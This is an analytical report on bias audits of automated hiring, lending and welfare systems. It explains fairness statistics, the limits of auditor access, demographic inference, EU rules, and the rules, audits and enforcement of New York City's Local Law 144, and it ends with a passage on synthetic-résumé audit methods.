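# Auditing deployed AI systems for bias without access to their production data: methods, costs and limits

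## What a bias audit measures and what an outside auditor can see

A bias audit tests whether an automated system's outputs differ between demographic groups in a way that counts as unfair under a stated measure. These systems score job applicants, approve or refuse loans, choose who sees an advertisement, or select welfare claims for investigation. Some laws require an audit, as New York City's does for hiring tools. In other cases, a regulator, a newspaper, a customer or the system's owner may want one. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, classify auditors by their relationship to the organisation being audited: an internal auditor belongs to it, an external auditor works for it under contract, and a third-party auditor, such as a regulator or a journalist, does not work for it.

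A bias audit would ideally use production data, the records of the people a deployed system has scored and its decisions about them. Outside auditors often cannot get these records, so they use invented applicants, artificial populations, pairs of inputs that differ only in a name, or calculations that the system's owner runs and reports to them. How much any of these can establish depends on the fairness measure used and on how much of the system the auditor can see.

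### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The simplest measures require only each person's group and whether the system advanced or approved them. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the system advances or approves. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

Suppose a résumé screener advances 100 of 200 applicants in one group and 76 of 200 in another. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.38, so the second group's impact ratio is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76. The screener fails the four-fifths rule in the US guidelines that four federal bodies adopted in 1978, under which enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

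A ratio carries no information about sample size, and for that an auditor needs a significance test. The usual one for two samples compares the gap between the rates with the gap that chance alone would tend to produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the pooled rate for both groups, 176/400 = 0.44. The denominator is about 0.0496, so z = 0.12 / 0.0496 ≈ 2.42. If the screener's true rates were equal, a gap at least this wide would occur in roughly 1.6% of samples. The difference is significant at the conventional 5% level, which corresponds to a z of 1.96.

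The two tests can disagree. With 25 of 50 applicants advanced against 19 of 50, the ratio is still 0.76, but z falls to 1.21, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 10,000 of 20,000 against 9,700 of 20,000, the ratio passes at 0.97, but z is 3.0. The guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) allow for both cases: a smaller difference may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. An auditor who invents the applicants also chooses the sample size, and a large enough sample will make almost any real gap statistically significant, however small.

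The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the impact ratio for approvals is 0.92, which passes easily, but the refusal rates are 2% and 10%, a fivefold difference. When a system selects people for something unwelcome, such as an investigation, selection is the harm, and a threshold designed for job offers may not be appropriate.

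Raghavan and Kim note in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review* that courts apply such tests in retrospect, to decide whether a practice deserves further scrutiny, while developers who adopt them as fairness metrics build them into the model's objective beforehand. An auditor then learns less from a pass, because the developer designed the model to achieve it.

### Counting mistakes instead of selections

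Selection rates ignore whether the system was right. Where the truth eventually comes out, an auditor can compare errors. Take a system that flags welfare claims for investigation, and call a flag on a sound claim a false positive. Three measures take the number of false positives in a group and divide it by different totals:

- The false positive rate divides by everyone in the group whose claim is sound. It is an honest claimant's chance of being flagged.
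- The false discovery rate divides by everyone in the group whom the system flags. It is the chance that a flagged person did nothing wrong.
- The false positive share divides by everyone in the group. It describes how heavily wrongful flags fall on the group as a whole.

These generally cannot all be equal across groups when the groups differ in their base rate, the proportion of claims that really do have a problem. Write b for the base rate, f for the false positive rate, and t for the true positive rate, the proportion of real problems that the system catches. Then:

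false positive share = f(1 − b)

false discovery rate = f(1 − b) / [ f(1 − b) + tb ]

If two groups have the same f, above zero, and different b, then f(1 − b) must differ. Equal false positive rates therefore rule out equal false positive shares. The false discovery rate differs too, unless t shifts to compensate. An invented case with a 10% false positive rate and a 60% true positive rate in both groups gives these figures:

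| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claims with a real problem | 100 | 200 |
| Real problems flagged | 60 | 120 |
| Sound claims flagged | 90 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | 60% | 40% |
| False positive share | 9% | 8% |

An honest claimant is equally likely to be wrongly flagged in either group, but 60% of flags in group A are wrong, compared with 40% in group B. If the false positive rates stay the same, lowering group A's false discovery rate to 40% would take 135 correct flags, and group A has only 100 real problems. Raising group B's rate to 60% would mean deliberately making the system worse, so that it caught about 53 of group B's real problems instead of 120. The two measures conflict unless the base rates match or the system makes no false positives. Choosing a measure is therefore a judgement about which burden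 matters most, and an owner who chooses after seeing the results can usually find a measure that makes the system look good.

Error measures also require data that many auditors lack. A rejected applicant never does the job, so nobody learns whether the rejection was a mistake, and hiring audits mostly use selection rates instead. In welfare, investigations establish the true outcomes, and if past investigators concentrated on one group, the recorded base rates will reflect that focus.

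Because groups overlap, a system can on average treat men and women alike, and Black and white applicants alike, and still treat Black women badly. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, tested how often this happens when developers try to repair a model, using prediction tasks built from US census survey data. Among repairs that narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one percentage point, 69.9% widened the gap between combined race-and-sex groups or reduced accuracy for the worst-served one. But two runs of the unrepaired model with different random seeds produced the same pattern 55.0% of the time. Results for small subgroups are noisy, so an audit that reports them needs a similar baseline.

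### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait, as when a screener marks an application down because the name is a woman's. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that burdens a group without adequate justification, regardless of intent. A screener that penalises career breaks might do this to women even without data on applicants' sex. Paired tests bear most directly on disparate treatment, and selection rates on disparate impact. Statistics alone do not settle an impact case, because the employer can reply that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission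 (EEOC), the US agency that enforces job discrimination law, treats the central question for any screening device as "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Auditors cannot answer that question from an impact ratio.

The federal government is retreating from disparate impact. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how adverse impact analysis applies to AI selection tools under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department issued an opinion challenging the constitutionality of the EEOC's reading of Title VII's impact provisions, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The EEOC's enforcement plan gives priority to disparate treatment, according to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC's Rescission*. The EEOC is also moving to rescind the guidelines that contain the four-fifths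 rule. The federal personnel office removed references to them from its own regulations on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

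Rescinding guidelines does not repeal the statute behind them, and the four-fifths rule is still used in practice. In August, *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (Gray and Rice, 2026) listed it among the usual statistical screens.

### Five levels of access

The lowest level of access is to public documents, which include published audit summaries, privacy notices and model cards (standard descriptions of a model's purpose, training and known limits). An auditor can check them for gaps, or for promises that the system's visible behavior contradicts. Cen and Alur note that when the social media company X published the structure of its recommendation system, readers learned that it drew half of a user's content from accounts the user did not follow. Design documents like this one do not give selection rates.

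With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the system and reads the outputs but cannot see its internals. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car and argue that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. This is mainly because the same training data or architecture can yield many models that behave differently, so only the trained model provides evidence about the system people face. Queries also let the auditor test cases that have not yet arisen and change one detail while holding the rest fixed.

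They go further and call the results of black-box audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. That seems too strong, because the guarantee holds only if the auditor tests the same version, with the same settings, that the employer or lender uses. Employers configure these tools themselves, a human may overrule the score, and a system built on a language model can give different answers to identical inputs. The auditor also cannot learn from queries who applies.

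With aggregate results, an auditor can measure outcomes for real applicants without seeing their individual records. The auditor specifies a calculation, the owner runs it on production data, and the auditor receives the totals. The impact ratio and the z-test above require only the number of applicants and the number advanced in each of two groups. The auditor has to trust the owner, however, because the auditor cannot see which records the owner dropped or how the owner defined "advanced". The auditor also has to go back to the owner for every new breakdown.

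Row-level production data removes much of that dependence. With each person's inputs, score and decision, an auditor can recompute the totals, compare applicants with similar qualifications, examine small subgroups, and look for proxies, which are features such as a postcode that carry information about a protected trait without naming it. Records alone cannot show what the system would have done if one applicant's name had been different, so the auditor has to query the system to find out.

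Model internals are the trained parameters, the source code and the training procedure. They are most useful for explaining a disparity and for learning what the developers knew or chose. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's news feed, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and an early look at the objective might have led someone to question it. But an auditor who has the full code and no data on applicants still can't tell how any real group fared. The five levels are ordered roughly from what owners release most readily to what they guard most closely, and a higher level does not always include the lower ones.

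### Why owners hold back

Privacy law gives owners a reason to withhold access, and often a good one, since hiring and welfare files are full of personal detail. Owners also have trade secrets to protect. California's privacy statute expressly exempts trade secrets from disclosure in its risk assessments, and Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial system. Wide access also creates security risks.

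An audit that finds a disparity also creates a liability risk, because it produces a document that could help a plaintiff. Gray and Rice advise that companies in some jurisdictions will test under attorney-client privilege because they would not otherwise feel able to test. A privileged audit may improve the system, but outsiders learn nothing from it.

Outside audits also take effort to arrange, because the vendor of a hiring tool holds the model while its customers hold the applicants' records. Technical and contractual barriers often keep vendors from accessing their customers' data, so they generally test on aggregated, public or synthetic data. An outside auditor who wants both the model and the records may have to negotiate with the vendor and every employer involved. Gray and Rice describe these obstacles from the vendors' side, since they wrote with a working group that included staff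 from Workday, LinkedIn and other vendors. Contracts can change, and in one of their examples a developer agrees to give an employer test access, for use with the employer's own hiring data or with synthetic data.

### When nobody recorded the group

Every measure so far assumes that the auditor knows who belongs to which group, but often nobody has that information. According to Tomar, this commonly happens because the institution never asked, people declined to answer, or the records are inconsistent. US law generally bars consumer lenders from asking an applicant's race, with mortgages the main exception. Most of the recruitment tools covered in *Fairness, bias and discrimination*, a review by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, put an optional demographic question at the end of the process and used the answers only to monitor bias. If members of one group or weaker candidates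 skip that question more often, the people who answer it don't represent the whole applicant pool.

Auditors in the United States are also losing an outside benchmark. *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026) reported in December that the EEOC had voted 2–1 to stop collecting data on the race and sex of companies' workers. The data covered employees, not applicants, but the agency had used them for six decades to look for signs of discrimination.

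Auditors fill the gap by inference. The best-known method in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which starts from the racial make-up of people with a given surname and adjusts it by where the person lives:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The people with a given surname might be 60% white and 40% Black. If one of them lives in a neighbourhood that holds four times as large a share of the country's Black population as of its white population, the probability that this person is Black is (0.4 × 4) / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1), or about 73%. If the neighbourhood instead holds four times as large a share of the white population as of the Black population, the probability is about 14%. The auditor can assign each person to the most likely group or weight each person by the probability of belonging to each group.

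Both approaches are subject to the method's errors. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated within a racial group. It works poorly where groups share surnames, as many Black and white Americans do, and it can mislead for people who changed their name on marriage or who live where their group is a small minority. Random mistakes mix the groups and shrink the measured gap. If the inference puts 20% of each group into the other, the earlier screener's selection rates of 50% and 38% appear to be 47.6% and 40.4%. The impact ratio then rises from 0.76 to 0.85 and z drops to 1.45, so the screener passes both of the tests it had failed.

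Errors that are not random can make a gap look larger than it is. If the method tends to misclassify Black applicants in prosperous, mostly white districts as white, and a lender approves those applicants more often, the people still labelled Black will look worse off than Black applicants as a whole. An auditor without any true labels cannot tell which distortion is larger. This is one argument for rules like New York City's, which excludes inferred demographics from its audits, though that rule leaves some people out.

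In Tomar's experiments, hiding labels from the training and repair stages changed the recommended repair in 37.3% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with another seed changed it in 53.8%. This is somewhat reassuring about partial records, but the evaluation still used every label, and the auditor of a live system does not have them all.

### What EU law allows

European law restricts the collection of the data that an ethnicity audit needs. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers this data in Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*. The article forbids processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, religious belief, health, sexual orientation and certain other traits unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Britain retains its own version of the article. Sex and age are not among the listed traits, so audits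 by sex or age need only satisfy the ordinary data protection rules.

The EU's AI Act added an exception that lets companies process data such as ethnicity to detect bias. In its original form, Article 10(5), it covered only providers, meaning developers, of high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models, but it does not require these newly covered groups to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have that duty from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

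The processing must be strictly necessary, and it is allowed only if other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data", would not do the job effectively. The organisation must secure the data, limit its reuse, record why it needed it, and delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. In January the EU's data protection bodies asked for the strict necessity test to stay, the National Law Review reported, and it did. Even so, *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the campaign group European Digital Rights, counts sensitive data among the areas where the amendments weaken or complicate safeguards.

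A company relying on Article 4a also cannot let other parties receive the sensitive data or access it in any other way. Read literally, this condition stops the company from giving an auditor a file listing each applicant's ethnicity, though the company can run the auditor's calculation and release group totals. It is less clear whether a contractor working inside the company's own systems counts as another party. The amended Act entitles public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law, but not private auditors, to obtain documentation on a system through the national market surveillance authority where they need it for their work.

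## New York City's bias audit law for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring software. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the world's first law requiring companies both to conduct and to publish such audits for commercial products. The city council passed it in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer may not use an automated employment decision tool in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, the employer has published a summary of the results, and candidates have received notice. Most of the detail comes from DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) and its FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

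### Who commissions the audit and who may carry it out

The duty falls on the employer or employment agency that uses the tool, not on the vendor that built it. A vendor may have its own product audited and share the results with customers, but each customer must still make sure that a valid audit exists. The law covers jobs at an office in the city, remote jobs attached to such an office, and employment agencies in the city. It applies to screening at any stage, but not to software that searches a résumé bank or invites people to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

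Coverage also depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool. The law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the rule, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, weights it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. An employer that gives a score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each is covered, but one that weights all three equally appears not to be.

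An auditor is not independent if it was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, or if during the audit it has an employment relationship with the employer or vendor, or a financial interest in either. DCWP does not approve auditors. One public comment on the draft rule, posted on DCWP's web page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, objected that auditors are also a commercial industry, with a reason to favour large clients, and that the city was leaving it unregulated.

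### What the auditor must calculate and publish

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, for each of the seven race and ethnicity categories in federal reporting, and for each combination of the two. That makes 23 groups. The rule illustrates this with invented figures, some of which appear here:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
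|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1,390 | 667 | 48.0% | 1.00 |
| Women | 1,181 | 555 | 47.0% | 0.98 |
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

In the example, only the 17 Native American women have a ratio below 0.8, and it would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of them. The gap between Black and white applicants passes the four-fifths rule but is statistically significant, with a z of about 2.6. The city's rule does not require the auditor to apply either test, and an employer could publish these figures without comment.

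The example also contains a mistake. Its race table lists 408 Hispanic applicants, 204 of them selected, but its table of combined groups lists 395, with 172 selected. The 13 extra applicants cannot account for 32 extra selections. The second set of figures would give a Hispanic impact ratio of 0.84 instead of 0.97. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found similar errors in real audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, they studied every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, and in some of them the selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied.

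An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must justify the omission and still give the group's size and rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio. Because the threshold is a share, an auditor with data on 100,000 applicants may omit a group of 1,900. In one of the rule's examples, with 168 applicants, groups of four people are too large to omit.

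The employer must post the summary, and the date it began using the tool, on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the audit date, the data source, the number of applicants in each group, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. Candidates who live in the city must receive ten business days' notice, with instructions for requesting another selection process, though the employer need not offer one. The law does not require an employer to stop using a tool, whatever the audit finds. Other laws still forbid discrimination, and DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

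### Turning scores into rates

Many tools give each applicant a score and let the employer set the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it, which the rule calls the scoring rate. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest group's scoring rate. In the rule's example, a tool scores 92 men and 76 women for "culture fit". It scores 54.3% of the men and 44.7% of the women above the median, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82.

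This measure can miss a disparity when the employer advances far fewer than half of the applicants. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

An earlier draft of the rule compared the groups' average scores. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that neither version captures differences across the whole range of scores, and that both seem to underestimate bias in a series of theoretical examples. They worked at Holistic AI, a firm that sells these audits. The firm had also warned DCWP that the measure could be misleading when the distribution of scores has two peaks. A group whose members score either very high or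 very low can have the same share above the median as a group clustered in the middle, but very different shares above other cut-offs.

The rule sets only a minimum, so an auditor can also report results at the cut-off the employer actually uses, or at several cut-offs. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one report that gave results for more than one cut-off.

### Historical, pooled and test data

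The auditor must normally start with historical data, the rule's term for production data. An employer may limit this data to one region or period, though DCWP says the audit should explain why.

An audit may pool records from several employers. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. The rule sets no minimum contribution and does not require the employers to have been hiring for the same kind of job, so a pooled result can hide a disparity in one job or at one company.

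Test data is allowed only when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit". The rule gives three examples:

- An employer about to use a tool for the first time may rely on other employers' records or on test data.
- An employment agency with six months of records, too few for an audit of its own, may add them to a pool or use test data.
- An employer with three years of records, enough for an audit, may use them alone or add them to a pool, but may not use test data.

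An audit that uses test data must explain why and describe how the auditor generated or obtained it. DCWP has set no other requirements for test data, to allow "flexibility and development of best practices". The data could be résumés written for invented people or something much cruder.

DCWP has not defined a "statistically significant bias audit" either, and leaves the decision to the auditor. The phrase is confusing, because significance is a property of a measured difference and not of an audit. A tool that treats two groups identically would rarely show a significant gap however many records the auditor had. The more useful question is whether there are enough records to detect a gap that matters. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two selection rates at the 5% level, an auditor needs roughly this many people in each group:

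n ≈ 7.84 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the true rates are 50% and 40%, a ratio of four-fifths, n is about 384. If they are 5% and 4%, the same ratio, n is about 6,700. An employer could easily have enough records to compare men with women but far too few to compare the 14 combined groups. DCWP's guidance does not specify which of these comparisons determines whether the employer may use test data.

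DCWP also allows test data when an employer has too little usable data because it never asked applicants for their race or sex. Cen and Alur point out that such an employer may have many records and still need synthetic data. The ban on inferred demographics avoids the errors of methods such as BISG, but the auditor may still replace real applicants with invented ones and assign each a race. Estimating race would introduce errors, but it would keep the real applicants and the tool's real decisions in the analysis.

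### What the published audits contain

The law's defenders can point to a new public record. In its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, submitted during the rulemaking, the research institute Data & Society described the law as making employers account openly for how their systems treat actual job seekers. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 44 reports from 31 organisations, covering 116 audits and tools from 22 vendors. They released the results as an open dataset, which nobody could have built if companies had kept the audits private.

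In 53% of the audits, employers published at least one impact ratio below 0.8, always in a comparison by race or by race and sex together. This is weaker evidence of unfair tools than it may seem, because an audit with 23 groups, several of them small, will often produce a low ratio by chance. The 53% figure is also compatible with a finding by Wright and colleagues that 96% of 386 ratios exceeded 0.8, because those ratios came from only 13 reports, about 30 in each, and half the reports could include a low ratio even if there were only a few in total.

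Gerchick and colleagues found that 75% of reports used historical data and 16% used test data. They could not identify the source for the other 9%. Some of the test data was worthless. In some audits, the applicants' scores came from a random number function in Python. Such scores contain no information about the tool, and with enough of them every group's impact ratio will approach 1.00. Other test data produced identical selection rates for every group. One audit based only on test data came with a dashboard that marked every result green, for "clear".

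The historical data also had problems. Audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to share results from the same analyses of tools made by HireVue, a vendor of hiring software. The pooling rules allow this, but someone applying to JetBlue cannot tell how much of the data, if any, came from JetBlue. In addition, 54% of audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible when each group's rate is divided by the highest rate. Auditors had disagreed about which groups could be used for comparison.

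Missing demographics did more damage. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could move the results. If the tool selected s of a group's a known applicants, and x other applicants are of unknown race, the group's true selection rate must satisfy:

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

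In the rule's first example, the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected every one, the Black selection rate would be 170/640, or 26.6%, and the impact ratio against white applicants would be 0.51. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. Bounds calculated this way show that 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed the same demographic mix as among the known applicants, the share fell to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for audits that employers present as reassurance. One auditor passed tools even when demographics were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed one.

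Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit each audit to a public repository in a machine-readable format, with the tool's version number, the date of its first use and the period the data covers. The rule already requires employers to publish the date of first use, but the researchers could not find it in 86% of audits, and 62% of audits did not identify the job. They also want employers to keep old audits online, because some had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same address.

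*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by practitioners who conduct these audits, proposes that auditors also check how the company governs the tool and whether it has assessed the risk of bias. The paper treats these as prerequisites for a sufficiently rigorous calculation of ratios. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino raise concerns about data reliability and about which demographic groups the law includes. Their company, Eticas, has built software for complying with the law.

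### Employers that decide the law does not cover them

Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen in the law's first six months. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, while more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The law may not cover much of that software, so the gap does not measure how many employers are breaking the law.

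The definition makes violations hard to identify. Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that companies essentially decide for themselves whether the law covers them. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, advises that employers can properly say the law does not cover them as long as human managers play the predominant role in decisions. The state bills it describes would close that gap and let applicants sue employers and vendors. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for the present situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell whether the employer is violating the law or is exempt from it. Applicants cannot tell either, since they cannot see how much weight a recruiter gave to a score.

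Some employers have responded by avoiding the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). The published audits therefore come from a self-selected group and may well show less bias than an audit of every hiring tool in the city would. Groves and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law has failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors said they had trouble getting the data they needed and worried that the law's vagueness would let bad actors choose favourable results.

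### Enforcement

The penalty for a violation can reach $1,500 a day, but DCWP has mostly waited for complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the agency's head told a council committee that DCWP was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, had received no new resources when the law passed, and was taking an "education-first approach". It had not received a significant number of complaints.

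In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential instances. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which often conducts audits under the law. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It had also taken the 32 names from lists of companies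 that had already published audits, so its check could not catch employers that had published nothing.

The Comptroller's staff also tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's information line. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt add that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers are complying, particularly since applicants who never received a notice may not know that an employer used a tool.

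DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route and track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and bring in technical experts to review the audits. It declined to research why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully all the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff had found.

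Official pages show little change since then. In August 2026 DCWP's main web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, listed no amendment to the rule and no enforcement action, and still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. The city council has ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, in *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026). DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a larger budget. In November WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicted more aggressive enforcement across the agency's work and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

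## Simulated applicants as a substitute for real hiring records

New York City's rules don't specify how an auditor may invent applicants. Some published audits use random scores, but some companies use a more careful method. They write résumés that are alike except for signals of race or sex, run them through the tool and compare the results. FairNow, a company that audits hiring software, sells a version of this method as a way to comply with the New York law. *FairNow*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, outlines the method. The OECD published the entry with the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which invites companies to submit case studies and warns in its *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* that a listing is not a government endorsement. The entry is best read as FairNow's own description of its product.

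### How a template audit works

FairNow starts with résumé templates that cover a range of jobs, specialisations and seniority levels, so that the set resembles the client's applicants. It then adds details that connect each résumé to a race and a gender, without changing anything relevant to the candidate's ability to do the job. The client's tool scores the résumés. For a New York audit, the auditor then calculates each group's selection or scoring rate and the impact ratios. Because the résumés are otherwise identical, FairNow attributes any difference in scores to the demographic details.

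Suppose an auditor writes 400 templates and makes two versions of each, one with a name common among white men and one with a name common among Black men. The tool advances 200 of the first set and 188 of the second. The impact ratio is 0.94, and the z-test for two separate samples gives only 0.85, so the tool appears to pass easily. But the résumés come in pairs, and the pairs in which both versions got the same answer contain no information about the effect of the name. Suppose the tool advanced only the white-named version in 16 pairs and only the Black-named version in 4. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses just these two counts, b and c:

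z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 12 / √20 ≈ 2.68

That is significant at the 5% level. Matching removes the variation between templates, so a paired test can detect effects that a comparison of unmatched applicants would miss.

Matching also makes the four-fifths rule a poor benchmark. Real groups of applicants can differ in their qualifications, which is one reason to tolerate some gap in their selection rates. Matched résumés have no such differences, so a tool that ignores the signals will produce a ratio of 1.00, and any systematic departure from 1.00 is a response to the signals. Gerchick and colleagues found published audits in which every group had the same selection rate, which is the result this design produces whenever a tool disregards names.

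Vendors apply the rule anyway. *AI Bias Testing For Candidate Scoring*, published by the hiring software company Dweet, reports a synthetic run in which the company's tool selected every candidate over 40 and 84.8% of those under 40. Dweet marked the result "Clear" because the ratio was 0.85. But it describes the résumés as having "broadly comparable" qualifications, so an auditor would want to know whether the tool responded to signs of age, the two sets of résumés differed in some way that mattered, or the sample was small enough for a 15-point gap to arise by chance.

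### What FairNow claims and what it admits

FairNow claims that its method protects privacy because the client does not have to give applicants' files to an outsider, which also saves time in procurement and privacy reviews. FairNow says a company can use the method to test a tool before launch, or when it has few records, little demographic data, or little data on particular segments. It also says it has used the method to test a large recruitment software provider's AI for bias by disability and gender identity, neither of which the New York rules cover. *Synthetic Fairness Simulation* advertises the approach as cheaper and less complex than a conventional audit.

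Simulated applicants protect privacy because they are not real people. They also help an auditor test for bias against rare groups. An auditor can write as many résumés for Native American women as for white men, even when only 17 Native American women actually applied. The results show whether the tool responds to signs that an applicant is a Native American woman, but not how those 17 applicants fared. Some groups are also hard to signal on a résumé. Few names, for example, suggest that an applicant belongs to "two or more races", one of New York's seven categories.

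Upwage, which sells an AI system that interviews applicants, carried out its own audit for *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026). It used 58,717 real interview sessions and inferred race and gender from names. Only 103 candidates fell into its "other" race category, and Upwage suggested synthetic data as one way to assess such small groups. Synthetic interviews could show whether the system responds to these candidates' names, but they would add nothing to what Upwage knows about the 103 real candidates.

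Auditors can sometimes test a tool before launch on real applications instead of simulated ones. FairNow's *Bias Audit for Ashby's Criteria Evaluation Model* (2024) covers a tool that Ashby, a recruitment software company, had released for early access less than two months before. To get enough data, Ashby's recruiting team ran the new model on real applications from earlier that year. Any employer that has kept old applications, along with the applicants' answers to a demographic survey, could do the same.

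FairNow admits that synthetic résumés may lack some of the nuance and variability of real ones and may lag behind changes in who applies. A larger limitation concerns what the comparison measures, and it would remain even if every template were perfectly realistic.

### Fictitious applicants and real employers

The design comes from field experiments on discrimination, whose history Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) trace in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*. In the 1970s the US housing department worked with community groups to send matched Black and white testers to ask about homes. But testers are expensive and can differ in ways that researchers do not notice. Researchers gradually moved to correspondence studies, in which they send written applications from fictitious people and vary one characteristic at random.

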